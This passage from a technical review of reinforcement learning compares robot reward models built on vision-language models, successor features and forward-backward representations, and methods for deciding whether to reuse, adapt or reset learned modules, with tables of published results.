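The test on new scenes used recordings from three institutions absent from all the compared models' training data. The paper's text gives 976 recordings, but its breakdown by robot adds up to 571. The table also includes Robo-Dopamine, a VLM trained to judge how much a task has progressed between two moments. It normally receives a goal image, but did not in this test.

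| Reward model | Correlation with time in successful attempts | Ranking of good and bad attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, full training data | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Robometer and RoboReward 4B start from VLMs of the same size, so comparing the last three rows roughly separates the effect of the training method from that of the data. Robometer's training method raised τ by 0.05, and its larger dataset added another 0.09. But on the two robots with two arms, Robometer ranked attempts better when it trained only on RoboReward's data (0.53 against 0.48, and 0.65 against 0.57).

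TOPReward's low scores conflict with the results of its developers, Chen and colleagues. On their own benchmark, it followed the order of successful recordings better than Robometer did, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.86 respectively. Both teams ran TOPReward on a Qwen3-VL model with eight billion parameters, but they used different recordings and correlation measures. Chen and colleagues also warn that putting the prompt in the VLM's usual chat format can substantially lower TOPReward's scores. Since each team's method scored higher on its own benchmark, tests by other researchers are more informative.

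### Training policies on a frozen reward model

All the policy experiments below kept the reward model frozen. They differ in how much the policy had already learned and whether the task was new.

| Experiment | Policy's earlier training | Task new to the reward model? | Task new to the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, two simulated tasks | None | Yes | Yes |
| Robometer, two real tasks, online | General robot policy | Yes, but a familiar robot | Yes |
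| Robometer, two real tasks, offline | None reported | Yes, and a new robot | No, it learned from recordings of the task |
| RoboReward, two real tasks | General robot policy | Yes | Yes |
| Large Reward Models, simulated tasks | Imitation | Yes | Apparently not |
| TOPReward, six real tasks | General robot policy | Yes, it had no reward training | No, it had 50 demonstrations of each |

The simulated Robometer experiment is the only one that started with an untrained policy. Liang and colleagues trained a version of the reward model on part of LIBERO, a benchmark of household tasks, then used it to train agents on two tasks from another part, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Over five seeds, agents learned two to four times as efficiently as they did with a sparse success reward. They also learned faster than agents whose reward model was trained without failed attempts or without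 comparisons.

For the real online tasks, Liang and colleagues started from π0, a general robot policy that turns random noise into movements. They froze π0 and trained a small policy to choose the noise, which steers π0 towards some of the movements it can already produce. The success rate for moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table rose from 20% to 85% after about 45 minutes of training with Robometer, compared with 55% using RoboReward 4B. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

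Each result comes from 20 trials. The two-stage gap is too large to attribute to luck, but the bowl gap is only a little over twice its standard error. The comparison also puts RoboReward at a disadvantage, because it was trained to score finished attempts but here had to score unfinished ones and decide when to end them.

In the offline experiment, the policy learned from a fixed set of expert and clumsy recordings without practising on the robot. Success with Robometer's reward averaged 2.4 times that of the best alternative, either RoboReward or a sparse reward. Liang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each method's training, which may overstate how well all the methods performed.

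Another team, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), has since tested Robometer offline in *Dream2Reward*. Policies succeeded in 28% of 200 real trials with Robometer's reward, compared with 17% for imitation alone. The team's own reward model, also called Dream2Reward, reached 34.5%. It predicts how the image features should change over the next half-second of a successful attempt, and rewards the robot when the actual change is similar in direction and size. Its lead over Robometer is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

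Chen and colleagues used TOPReward for imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, giving more weight to the parts of each demonstration where TOPReward's score rose. The policy's average score over six tasks rose from 4.8 to 6.8 out of 10. This is a less demanding test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, because the policy still copies demonstrations and has little opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

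### Do more accurate rewards train better policies?

Lee and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained policies on three simulated tasks, using reward models taken from different stages of training, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the final performance of the policy trained with it.

They then tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 real recordings whose scores people had checked. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, had an error of 0.91. Stronger general models have appeared since, so the ranking is out of date.

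Lee and colleagues then used two of these models to supply rewards for a real robot arm and compared them with a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure.

| Reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate model trained better policies on both tasks. It achieved 64% of the gain from human rewards on the first and 88% on the second.

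But a reward model that scores well on a benchmark may not give useful rewards elsewhere. Wu and colleagues took a policy trained by imitation and used several reward models to refine it on simulated tasks from ManiSkill3.

| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress version | 58.9% |
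| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Training with TOPReward or RoboReward made the policy worse, which is negative transfer. The evidence is stronger for TOPReward, because RoboReward's drop is small relative to the variation between evaluations. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward, so another run could change the ranking, especially of the top two learned rewards. Even the simulator's reward added only five points, which leaves little room to distinguish good reward models. As in Liang and colleagues' experiment, RoboReward had to score unfinished attempts.

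A policy can learn from a reward with a poorly calibrated scale as long as better behaviour usually scores higher. The progress version of Large Reward Models had an average error of 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of only 0.273 if the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 progress levels, as the training frames were. The progress version still produced the best policy of any learned reward in the table. On attempts from the ManiSkill3 tasks, it ordered pairs of states correctly 80% of the time before the policy had improved.

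Checking whether a reward model follows the order of a successful video is a weaker test. Robo-Dopamine had a correlation of 0.80 on this measure in Robometer's tests. But when Zhang and colleagues used it to score 400 real attempts, its scores separated successes from failures worse than chance. A successful demonstration contains none of the dropped objects and wrong turns that a learning policy produces, so a reward model can follow it well without detecting mistakes.

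More accurate rewards therefore seem to train better policies, provided that the accuracy test includes failures and resembles the way the policy will use the reward. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues add that a better policy doesn't show that the reward measured progress accurately, because exploration and policy design also affect the result.

### False success and other documented failures

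A false success is most harmful when the reward model also decides when an attempt ends. In Liang and colleagues' online experiment, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt and rewarded the mistake. In the two-stage task, a false success can also advance the robot to the lid stage while the corn is still outside the pot.

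Policies can also learn to produce states that only look successful. Zhang and colleagues trained new agents on the two LIBERO tasks with Robo-Dopamine's reward. The reward rose during training, but the agents solved neither task. On the microwave task, the agents succeeded only 0.5% of the time at the 20% of training checkpoints with the highest reward. Agents using Dream2Reward came close to full success on both tasks. Robo-Dopamine can combine several camera views with a goal image, but Zhang and colleagues gave it a single view, so it may do better with its full input.

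The form of the reward probably contributed, because the agents received the progress score itself at every step. An agent could collect high reward repeatedly by staying in a state that wrongly looked nearly finished, as with the old goal in the corridor. Rewarding only changes in the score would be closer to potential-based shaping and would make waiting in such a state much less rewarding, but a separate success reward would then have to define the task.

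Progress models can also fail to detect when an attempt goes wrong. In Dream2Reward's recordings, the scores from Robometer and Robo-Dopamine often stayed high after the robot dropped an object or stalled near the goal. On another set of recordings, Robometer gave below-neutral rewards to 41% of the steps in poor attempts, compared with 75% for Dream2Reward.

An exploring policy makes this problem worse because it reaches states that are rare in demonstrations. Wu and colleagues measured how often their progress model correctly ordered pairs of states produced by the policy. It was right 80% of the time before the policy's refinement and 93% after. The reward was therefore less accurate when the policy had more to learn, although the policy already succeeded more than half the time before refinement. An untrained policy would presumably produce even less familiar behaviour.

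Changing the camera position may also cause errors, but the published tests don't isolate its effect. Lee and colleagues found that errors differed widely between groups of recordings, but these groups varied in robot, scene and viewpoint together. RoboReward 8B's average error was 0.67 overall and 1.39 for one two-armed robot. Liang and colleagues left one dataset's wrist-camera videos out of training because the narrow view often did not show the object the robot was handling. Filming the same attempts from several positions would show how much camera position alone affects the error.

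Some errors occur because the model never receives the information it needs. Robometer bases each score on at most eight frames, so it may miss an important event early in a long task. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a robot that must pick up several objects in turn. The first and second pickups can look almost identical even though they represent different amounts of progress. Liang and colleagues note that a video model cannot measure contact forces, so it may not detect an unstable grasp until the object visibly slips.

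### When fine-tuning or updating helps

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 successful and failed attempts at 16 tasks. They either trained small adapters, like those FLoRA added to reward models, or retrained the full model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original VLM on the same data.

| Reward model | Correlation with time | Ranking (τ) | Final reward, success minus failure |
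|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, zero-shot | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Original VLM, fully fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Robometer, adapter | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Robometer, fully fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning clearly made Robometer more accurate, and the adapter achieved almost all of the improvement. The original VLM learned to follow time but still barely distinguished success from failure, so the earlier training on many robots still helped even with data for the new tasks. Liang and colleagues did not train policies with the fine-tuned models, so the effect on robot performance is unknown.

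Lee and colleagues provide some of that missing evidence in simulation. They fine-tuned a VLM on recordings of the tasks, with progress labels from the simulator, and policies learned nearly as well from its scores as from the true reward. Policies learned much less well from a version trained only to recognise success. These results suggest that task-specific fine-tuning is worthwhile when the designer has recordings with reliable progress labels. On a real robot, a person usually has to provide those labels.

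Specialising a VLM for robots in general can also make its scores safer to use. Wu and colleagues scored 60 attempts at each of four real tasks, then trained the policy to imitate the high-scoring ones. With scores from the original VLM, success rose on two tasks but fell on the other two, including a drop from 47% to 18% on opening a drawer. With scores from their specialised model, success rose on all four. The original VLM still gave slightly better results on one task, pulling a tissue from a box, where success rose from 8% to 95% with its scores and to 88% with the specialised model's.

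None of these policy experiments updated the reward model during training. The closest evidence is the small further gain that RoboLongR got from lowering the high scores of failed attempts. Such corrections could reduce false successes, but they require an independent signal that the attempt failed. In Liang and colleagues' automatic setup, the reward model supplied both the reward and the success signal, so the system would need a separate check to learn from its own false successes.

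## Reusing predictions instead of rewards: successor features and forward-backward representations

An agent given a zero-shot reward still has to learn a policy. With successor features, the reusable module instead stores predictions of what will follow each action, and the new task supplies the reward. Combining the two immediately gives the agent a value for every action, and therefore a zero-shot policy.

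### Separating predictions from rewards

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) studies tasks that share states, actions and dynamics but have different rewards. It describes each step by a list of features φ, such as the amounts of gold and silver the agent collects. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = φ·w, where the weights w define the task.

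Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are the features of the successive steps, the value of the action is

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w.

The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of each feature. They depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on w, so the agent can compute the old policy's values for a new w immediately. It can learn ψ with ordinary value-learning methods by treating each feature as a reward. On a new task it only has to find w, which it can do by linear regression on a sample of rewards.

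This shows how good an old policy would be at the new task, but the old policy may be a poor choice. Barreto and colleagues therefore store several policies π₁, …, πₙ and combine them with a rule called generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of the stored policies:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w.

They proved that the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy from every state. If the stored values contain errors of up to ε, the guarantee weakens to

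Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ),

which allows a loss of up to 20ε when γ = 0.9.

### Gold, silver and a wet floor

A robot is in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with one piece of gold in the left cell and one piece of silver in the right. It has two stored policies. The gold policy fetches the gold and then stays put, and the silver policy does the same with the silver. On the new task, gold is worth 1 and silver 0.5, so w = (1, 0.5).

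| First step | Policy followed afterwards | Gold in ψ | Silver in ψ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Gold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | Silver | 1 | 0.81 | 1.405 |
| Right | Gold | 0.81 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Right | Silver | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The robot goes left, takes the gold and then crosses to the silver. It earns 1.405, the best possible total, while the stored policies would earn only 1 and 0.5 by themselves.

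Now suppose the floor of the middle cell is wet and the robot receives a reward of −2 each time it returns there. The robot collects nothing when it enters that cell, so both features are zero there and the predicted reward is zero for any w. More reward samples cannot change this. The regression still gives w = (1, 0.5), and the robot still crosses the corridor. It earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.405 = −0.395, when it could have earned 1 by staying with the gold. A third feature that counted returns to the middle cell would fix the problem, but the robot would first have to learn to predict that feature under both stored policies.

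Barreto and colleagues also bounded the loss relative to the best policy for the new task. If the stored policies are optimal for tasks with weights wⱼ, the loss is at most

[2/(1 − γ)] × (φ_max minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list. A task close to one the agent has already solved is therefore safe, at least in principle. In the dry corridor, the nearest old task has weights (1, 0), so the bound is 20 × 0.5 = 10, while the actual loss is zero. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly, and shows that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as the features.

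In Barreto and colleagues' main experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The values of the three object types changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. Successor features achieved more than twice the average return of another method that reuses old policies, which in turn achieved about twice the return of plain Q-learning. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved on eight others. But its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the eight test tasks changed only the weights.

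### Forward-backward representations

Someone still has to choose the features. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) replaces them with predictions of which states the agent will visit. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after the agent takes action a in s and then follows a given policy. If the reward r depends only on the state, the value of the action is the sum of M(s, a, s′)r(s′) over all states s′.

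A full table of M would be enormous, and each policy would need its own. Touati and Ollivier approximate it with two neural networks, F and B, that each output a list of d numbers:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′).

The forward representation F describes where an action leads, and the backward representation B describes how the agent can reach a state. The factor ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which s′ occurs, and z is a list of d numbers that selects a policy. Substituting this into the sum gives

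Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z_r, where z_r = Σ ρ(s′)r(s′)B(s′) = E[r(s′)B(s′)].

The agent can therefore turn any reward into a task vector z_r by averaging B over stored states, weighting each state by its reward. It can use z = B(goal) to reach a single goal, and subtract a multiple of B(s) from z to avoid a dangerous state s on the way.

The policy for each z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. When z = z_r, this quantity is the policy's own value for reward r, so the policy always takes the best action according to its own values. That is the condition for an optimal policy. Training uses random vectors z and transitions without rewards, so it needs no list of tasks. On a new task, the agent calculates one average and starts acting. (If nobody can supply the reward as a formula, it first has to collect some reward samples.)

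The guarantee of optimality assumes an exact factorisation, which generally requires a very large d. With a smaller d, z_r loses some information about the reward. Suppose two neighbouring cells have the same B and are equally common in the data. A reward of 1 in one and −1 in the other gives z_r = 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either cell. Touati and Ollivier observed some local blurring of rewards, although about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation in their experiments.

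### How close zero-shot policies come to training on the task

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) made the main comparison with training on the target task in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* They trained forward-backward (FB) representations and ten kinds of successor features on stored transitions without rewards, then tested them on 13 simulated control tasks. For comparison, they added each task's rewards to the same transitions and trained a policy with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With good data, FB policies reached 85% of the TD3 score without training on the task. Successor features based on the Laplacian, which captures how easily the agent can move between states, also did well, but most other kinds were inconsistent.

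The TD3 agent could not practise in the environment either. The 85% therefore measures the performance lost by preparing for all rewards instead of one. The gap to an agent that practises the task could be wider.

Further training from the zero-shot starting point may not close that gap easily. Touati and Ollivier proposed adding a learned correction, initialized at zero, to the FB values, but did not need it in their experiments. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) lists fine-tuning on the target task among its negative results.

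*SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, November 2026) reports a broader comparison, with 18 tasks and eight seeds. Its method, spectral universal advantage features, predicts the consequences of actions under one fixed behaviour policy, as does one-step FB, from *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026). HILP and ICVF obtain their features from learned value functions. The table shows average returns for the two running robots and success rates for the other two domains.

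| Domain | Laplacian | FB | One-step FB | HILP | ICVF | SUAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 228 | 400 | 379 | 393 | 619 | 445 |
| Cheetah | 125 | 271 | 378 | 116 | 187 | 375 |
| Ant in a large maze | 9% | 25% | 30% | 34% | 23% | 35% |
| Arm moving a cube | 6% | 2% | 3% | 30% | 13% | 21% |

A different method performed best in each domain, and none moved the cube in more than 30% of attempts. Tang and colleagues did not train an agent on each task for comparison, so it is unclear whether the low success rates come from the zero-shot methods or from the stored data.

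Scores also vary a lot between papers. On the same four Walker tasks, *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 661 for FB and 516 for Laplacian features, but its methods were trained on data from a novelty-seeking exploration algorithm, and it selected the highest-scoring evaluations. A module's scores can also differ widely between similar tasks. In the same paper, FB with a robot arm scored 75 on reaching the top right and 4 on reaching the top left. The Walker tasks are also a fairly narrow test of whether a module can handle any reward, because, according to *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the walking and running rewards are the standing reward plus a reward for forward speed.

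A designer who knows roughly what rewards to expect can train for a narrower range of them. Touati and Ollivier suggest training B only on the relevant part of the state, such as the agent's position. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) instead gives the policy the reward weights as an input. The agent collects experience on one task, and training recomputes the rewards for that experience with each weight multiplied by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. Over 23 tasks, this improved performance on the original task by about 10%, and the policy could also adjust to related rewards without further training. More varied exploration made the policy easier to adjust but reduced its performance on the original task.

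### When the policy outgrows the predictions

Successor features describe what happens if the agent takes one action and then goes back to the stored policy. They become misleading as the agent improves. Suppose the corridor robot has only the gold policy's predictions. It goes right, because the table gives 1.31 for right and 1 for left. The value for left is too low because the gold policy would stay put after taking the gold. If the robot relearns the predictions for its improved policy, it finds that it would now collect the silver if it were in the middle cell without the gold. A second round extends this to the left cell, and only then does the robot see that going left is worth 1.405. (This assumes that it stays put when two actions look equally good.)

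FB tries to avoid the problem by learning predictions for every policy it might use. SUAF learns them for a single policy, so without further training it offers one round of improvement. Tang and colleagues worked out how far the policy can move before the predictions need refreshing. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge. If SUAF keeps all its features, the mean squared error from reusing the old predictions is at most

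γL²D / [2(1 − γ)],

where L is the largest difference in value between two actions in the same state, over both policies and all rewards up to a fixed size. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 4.5L²D. The mean squared error cannot exceed L² in any case, so the bound gives no information once D passes 0.22. With two actions, that is about the change from a 50–50 choice to an 82–18 one.

Tang and colleagues tested refreshing in small navigation environments where all the tasks shared one policy. Whenever D passed a set limit, they collected new transitions with the current policy, continued training the features from their existing parameters, and measured later changes relative to that policy.

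In a 50-cell grid, returns rose on all five tasks over 100 iterations. One task came close to the optimal return, two reached about 83% of it, one reached 64% and one only 23%. In a larger environment with four rooms, returns on the four tasks ended between 39% and 59% of optimal. The final policies in the grid had diverged from the initial ones by 1.4 to 1.6, far beyond the range in which the bound is useful. These results are averages over three runs, and Tang and colleagues report no matching run without refreshes, so it is unclear how much the refreshes contributed. Each refresh also requires new experience, so the method loses the main advantage of a zero-shot policy.

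### Rewards that the learned features miss

The SUAF experiments include a case much like the wet floor. Tang and colleagues tested two kinds of held-out reward, one that depends only on the agent's location and one that also depends on its action. The scores below are shares of the possible improvement, where 0 is the behaviour policy's return and 1 is the optimal return. In the columns marked "+ immediate", as always in SUAF, the module learned only the delayed effects of actions, and the agent calculated each action's immediate reward exactly.

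| Environment and reward | FB | FB + immediate | One-step FB | One-step FB + immediate | SUAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, location only | 0.890 | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
| Grid, location and action | 0.058 | 0.554 | 0.072 | 0.685 | 0.975 |
| Four rooms, location only | 0.660 | 0.595 | 0.321 | 0.322 | 0.640 |
| Four rooms, location and action | 0.111 | 0.398 | 0.038 | 0.483 | 0.632 |

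FB did slightly better than SUAF when the reward depended only on location, but gained almost nothing when the reward also depended on the action. Calculating the immediate reward separately recovered much of the loss. The new task already gives the agent the immediate reward, so there is little reason to make the module compress it.

Very sparse rewards are harder to fix. In Taxi, a small grid world where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, the delivery reward occurs in only 4 of 2,400 reachable state-action pairs. SUAF orders its features by how strongly actions affect them, and this reward depends mostly on those that actions affect least. Even when the features were calculated exactly from the environment, the first 280 barely improved the policy, and it became optimal only with all 399. Learned features gave almost no improvement, because the features that actions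 affect least are also the hardest to learn accurately.

Tang and colleagues partly solved this with potential-based shaping. They chose a potential that moves most of the reward into the immediate part, so the module only has to predict what its strongest features can represent. This improves the module's approximation without changing the optimal policy. With four learned features, the agent achieved 24.6% of the possible improvement.

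### Thin data and changed dynamics

The shaping result also depended on how much of the environment the data covered, because Tang and colleagues estimated the potential from stored transitions. The score was the full 0.246 with 1,000,000 transitions, 0.198 with 300,000, 0.064 with 100,000, and close to zero with 30,000. Even 30,000 transitions average more than 12 per state-action pair, but they were unevenly spread and missed some pairs.

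FB has a similar weakness. Touati and Ollivier state that it does not solve exploration, so it needs data from an explorer that has already visited the relevant parts of the environment. If the data never include a door opening, the module cannot learn what lies behind it, even if it is later given a correct reward for reaching the next room.

A change in dynamics can make previously accurate predictions wrong. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that successor features depend on both the policy and the environment's transitions. Suppose the floor is dry again, but someone reverses the corridor robot's controls. The robot presses left, which it predicts will earn 1.405, but moves right and collects the silver. It then keeps pressing left to reach the gold, which holds it against the right wall forever. It earns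 0.5, even though its weights for gold and silver are correct.

A reward that scores outcomes rather than actions can still work after the dynamics change, as AIRL's did on the disabled ant, but the agent has to learn a new policy for moving. With successor features, the agent can skip that learning when only the reward changes. When the dynamics change, it can keep the reward weights w but has to relearn the successor features ψ.

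## Deciding whether to reuse, adapt or start afresh

When only an agent's controls have changed, a designer can tell which part of a module to keep. More often, nobody knows in advance how the new task differs from the old ones, so the designer has to decide on limited evidence whether to reuse the module, adapt it or start afresh. Most research on this choice concerns policies, so it applies only indirectly to reward modules.

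### When old parameters are worse than random ones

In continual reinforcement learning, an agent learns tasks one after another. The simplest approach is fine-tuning, in which the agent starts each task with the parameters it had at the end of the last one. *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon et al., 2025; first circulated as *Reset & Distill*, 2024) compares fine-tuning with resetting the agent to random parameters.

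Their first experiment used three Meta-World tasks. Starting from scratch, soft actor-critic and PPO both learned to push an object past a wall almost perfectly within 3 million steps. Agents that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole did not learn the pushing task at all in the same number of steps.

The failure seems to depend on which task came before, rather than on loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. The same agents went on to do much better on a third task, closing a window. Four published remedies for plasticity loss also left success on the pushing task far below the level reached by agents trained from scratch.

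Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 two-task experiments. They chose 24 tasks that agents could learn from scratch and sorted them into eight groups by the first word of each task's name. For each pairing of groups, they drew tasks at random and compared success on the second task with success when agents learned that task from scratch.

PPO showed more negative transfer than soft actor-critic. With soft actor-critic, the "Plate" tasks rarely caused negative transfer or were affected by it. The "Push" tasks caused little negative transfer in later tasks but tended to be affected when they came second, and the "Sweep" tasks both caused it and were affected by it.

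The choice of tasks favours resetting, because when an agent already succeeds almost every time from scratch, transfer can only help it learn faster. Transfer can do little harm on a task the agent cannot learn from scratch.

Resetting a policy erases its old skills, so Ahn and colleagues train a second network to copy each new policy while continuing to imitate stored actions from earlier tasks. Resetting the policy leaves a separate reward module intact. Joint updating can still overwrite what the module learned earlier, so it makes sense to keep a copy of the original.

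CenRA's transfer test trained new policies, so it avoided the failure that Ahn and colleagues found. A pre-trained reward agent could in principle also be a worse starting point than an untrained one, though this did not happen on CenRA's closely related tasks.

### Trying old knowledge on the new task first

Always resetting wastes useful knowledge when tasks are related. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents FAME, a method that uses early experience on the new task to decide whether to reset. FAME has a fast learner for the current task and a meta learner that combines the policies from all the tasks so far.

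When a new task arrives, FAME briefly tries three policies on it: the meta learner's, the fast learner's from the previous task, and a random one. It then tests the hypotheses

H₀: V_meta ≤ max(V_last, V_random)

H₁: V_meta > max(V_last, V_random),

where each V is the policy's expected return on the new task. If the evidence rejects H₀, the fast learner starts with the meta learner's knowledge. Otherwise, FAME compares the other two and either fine-tunes the last policy or resets. In the Meta-World experiments, Sun and colleagues skipped the formal test and took whichever policy scored best over ten episodes. They recommend a rigorous test when safety is critical.

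They measured forward transfer as (A − A_reset) / (1 − A_reset), where A is the area under the learning curve with transfer and A_reset is the area with resetting, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If A_reset is 0.6 and A is 0.7, the score is 0.25.

| New tasks | Fine-tuning | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Three simplified Atari games, often repeated | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Versions of Freeway | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Versions of Space Invaders | 0.65 | 0.63 |
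| Meta-World robot tasks | −0.265 | −0.003 to 0.022 |

On Meta-World, both versions of FAME avoided the large loss from fine-tuning but gained almost nothing over resetting, with standard errors of about 0.015. FAME's gains came from the games, where the new task was a repeat or a variation of an old one. In the simplified Atari games, FAME chose the meta learner 95.1% of the time when the game had appeared before, and more often reset when the game was new.

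FAME also retained earlier tasks much better. At the end of the Meta-World sequences, it succeeded on 73% to 77% of attempts across all the tasks, compared with 9% for agents that reset each time. Those agents' success rate on each task had fallen by an average of 71 percentage points since they learned it.

In the simplified Atari games, the trials used only 600 of each task's 500,000 steps, and in Meta-World the agent also learned from the data they produced. But such short trials can miss useful knowledge. A policy that succeeds in 10% of episodes has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, and with a sparse reward it would then look no better than a random policy. The trials also measure how well a policy performs at the start, which may differ from how well it learns.

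Testing a reward model takes more compute because the designer has to train a policy with it before there is any behaviour to score. A fair trial needs at least two training runs, one with the module and one without. Short runs could also lead to the wrong decision. In Konidaris and colleagues' beacon experiment, a partly reliable beacon slowed agents in the first episode but helped them soon afterwards, so a designer who stopped after one episode would have rejected a useful module.

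### Choosing the best worst case

In *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that cannot try the target task before it has to perform. The source and target tasks share a reward but have different dynamics. The designer knows only an upper limit, Γ, on the distance between the target's dynamics and those of each source.

For each source, the method considers all the dynamics within that distance and calculates the lowest value a policy could have under any of them. The target's dynamics are among those considered, so this gives a lower bound f(π) on the policy's true value V(π). The agent uses the policy π_f with the highest lower bound. If π* is the best policy for the target, then

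V(π*) − V(π_f) ≤ V(π*) − f(π*).

This holds because V(π_f) is at least f(π_f), which is at least f(π*). For example, suppose the best policy is worth 10 but has a lower bound of 6, while a more cautious policy is worth 8 and has a lower bound of 7. The agent picks the cautious policy and loses 2, which is less than the guaranteed maximum loss of 4.

With several sources, the highest of the valid lower bounds is still a valid lower bound. The method therefore takes the maximum for each state and action, which lets it use different sources in different parts of the environment. An alternative version averages across the sources, so a very different source can lower the estimate.

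Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions in FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. The total variation distances between the three sources' dynamics and the target's were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3. A distance of 0.3 means that the probability of some outcome differs by 30 percentage points. They report that, over ten seeds, taking the maximum used the most informative source effectively and avoided negative transfer.

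This was a fairly easy test because two of the three sources were almost identical to the target. A harder test would set Γ too small for the distant source. The supposed lower bound from that source could then be higher than the policy's true value, and taking the maximum would favour that bound because it was too high.

In another of their experiments, a robot can search for empty cans or wait for someone to bring one. A failed search drains its battery and incurs a large penalty. Searches succeeded 85% to 90% of the time in the seven source environments but only 10% of the time in the target. Ordinary transfer methods learned to search, while the pessimistic ones learned to wait. With a small uncertainty allowed in the target's dynamics, the worst-case value was 134 for the pessimistic policies, 53 for ordinary transfer and 148 for a policy trained on the target itself.

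But since the method uses no data from the target, it would have chosen the same policy for any target. The robot would still wait if searches in the target succeeded 90% of the time. A designer who knows nothing about how similar the tasks are has to set Γ to its maximum. Every source then gives the same bound, so the agent learns nothing from the sources' dynamics. Zhang and colleagues concede that inaccurate prior knowledge can make their method perform worse than training on a random mix of environments.

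### When similar-looking tasks mislead

A less demanding option is to choose the source that most resembles the target. *FAST* (Capurso, Piccoli and Bacciu, 2025) does this in a driving simulator, with a library of policies trained on tasks such as highways, intersections and roundabouts. It compresses a few images and a short written description of each task into a list of numbers, then compares the lists by cosine similarity. If the best match exceeds a threshold, that source policy controls the car for a fixed number of steps while the new policy learns from the experience. Otherwise, the new policy controls the car. FAST repeats the comparison throughout training.

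The table gives the average reward on three racetracks. For the oval track, Capurso and colleagues report results only after the full 10 million steps.

| Method | Training steps | Oval | Racetrack | Harder racetrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 10 million | 55 | 208 | 209 |
| FAST, images only | 10 million | 54 | 231 | 220 |
| FAST, images and text | 10 million | 108 | 230 | 196 |
| FAST, images only | 2 million | – | 160 | 171 |
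| FAST, images and text | 2 million | – | 214 | 152 |

Capurso and colleagues emphasise that FAST achieved comparable results with a fifth of the training. Both versions trained for 2 million steps drove farther than the from-scratch agent on both racetracks. However, the researchers do not report the from-scratch agent's results after 2 million steps, so the size of the saving in training is unclear. Each result comes from a single training seed, and the doubling on the oval is a difference of less than two standard errors even if we count only the variation between test episodes.

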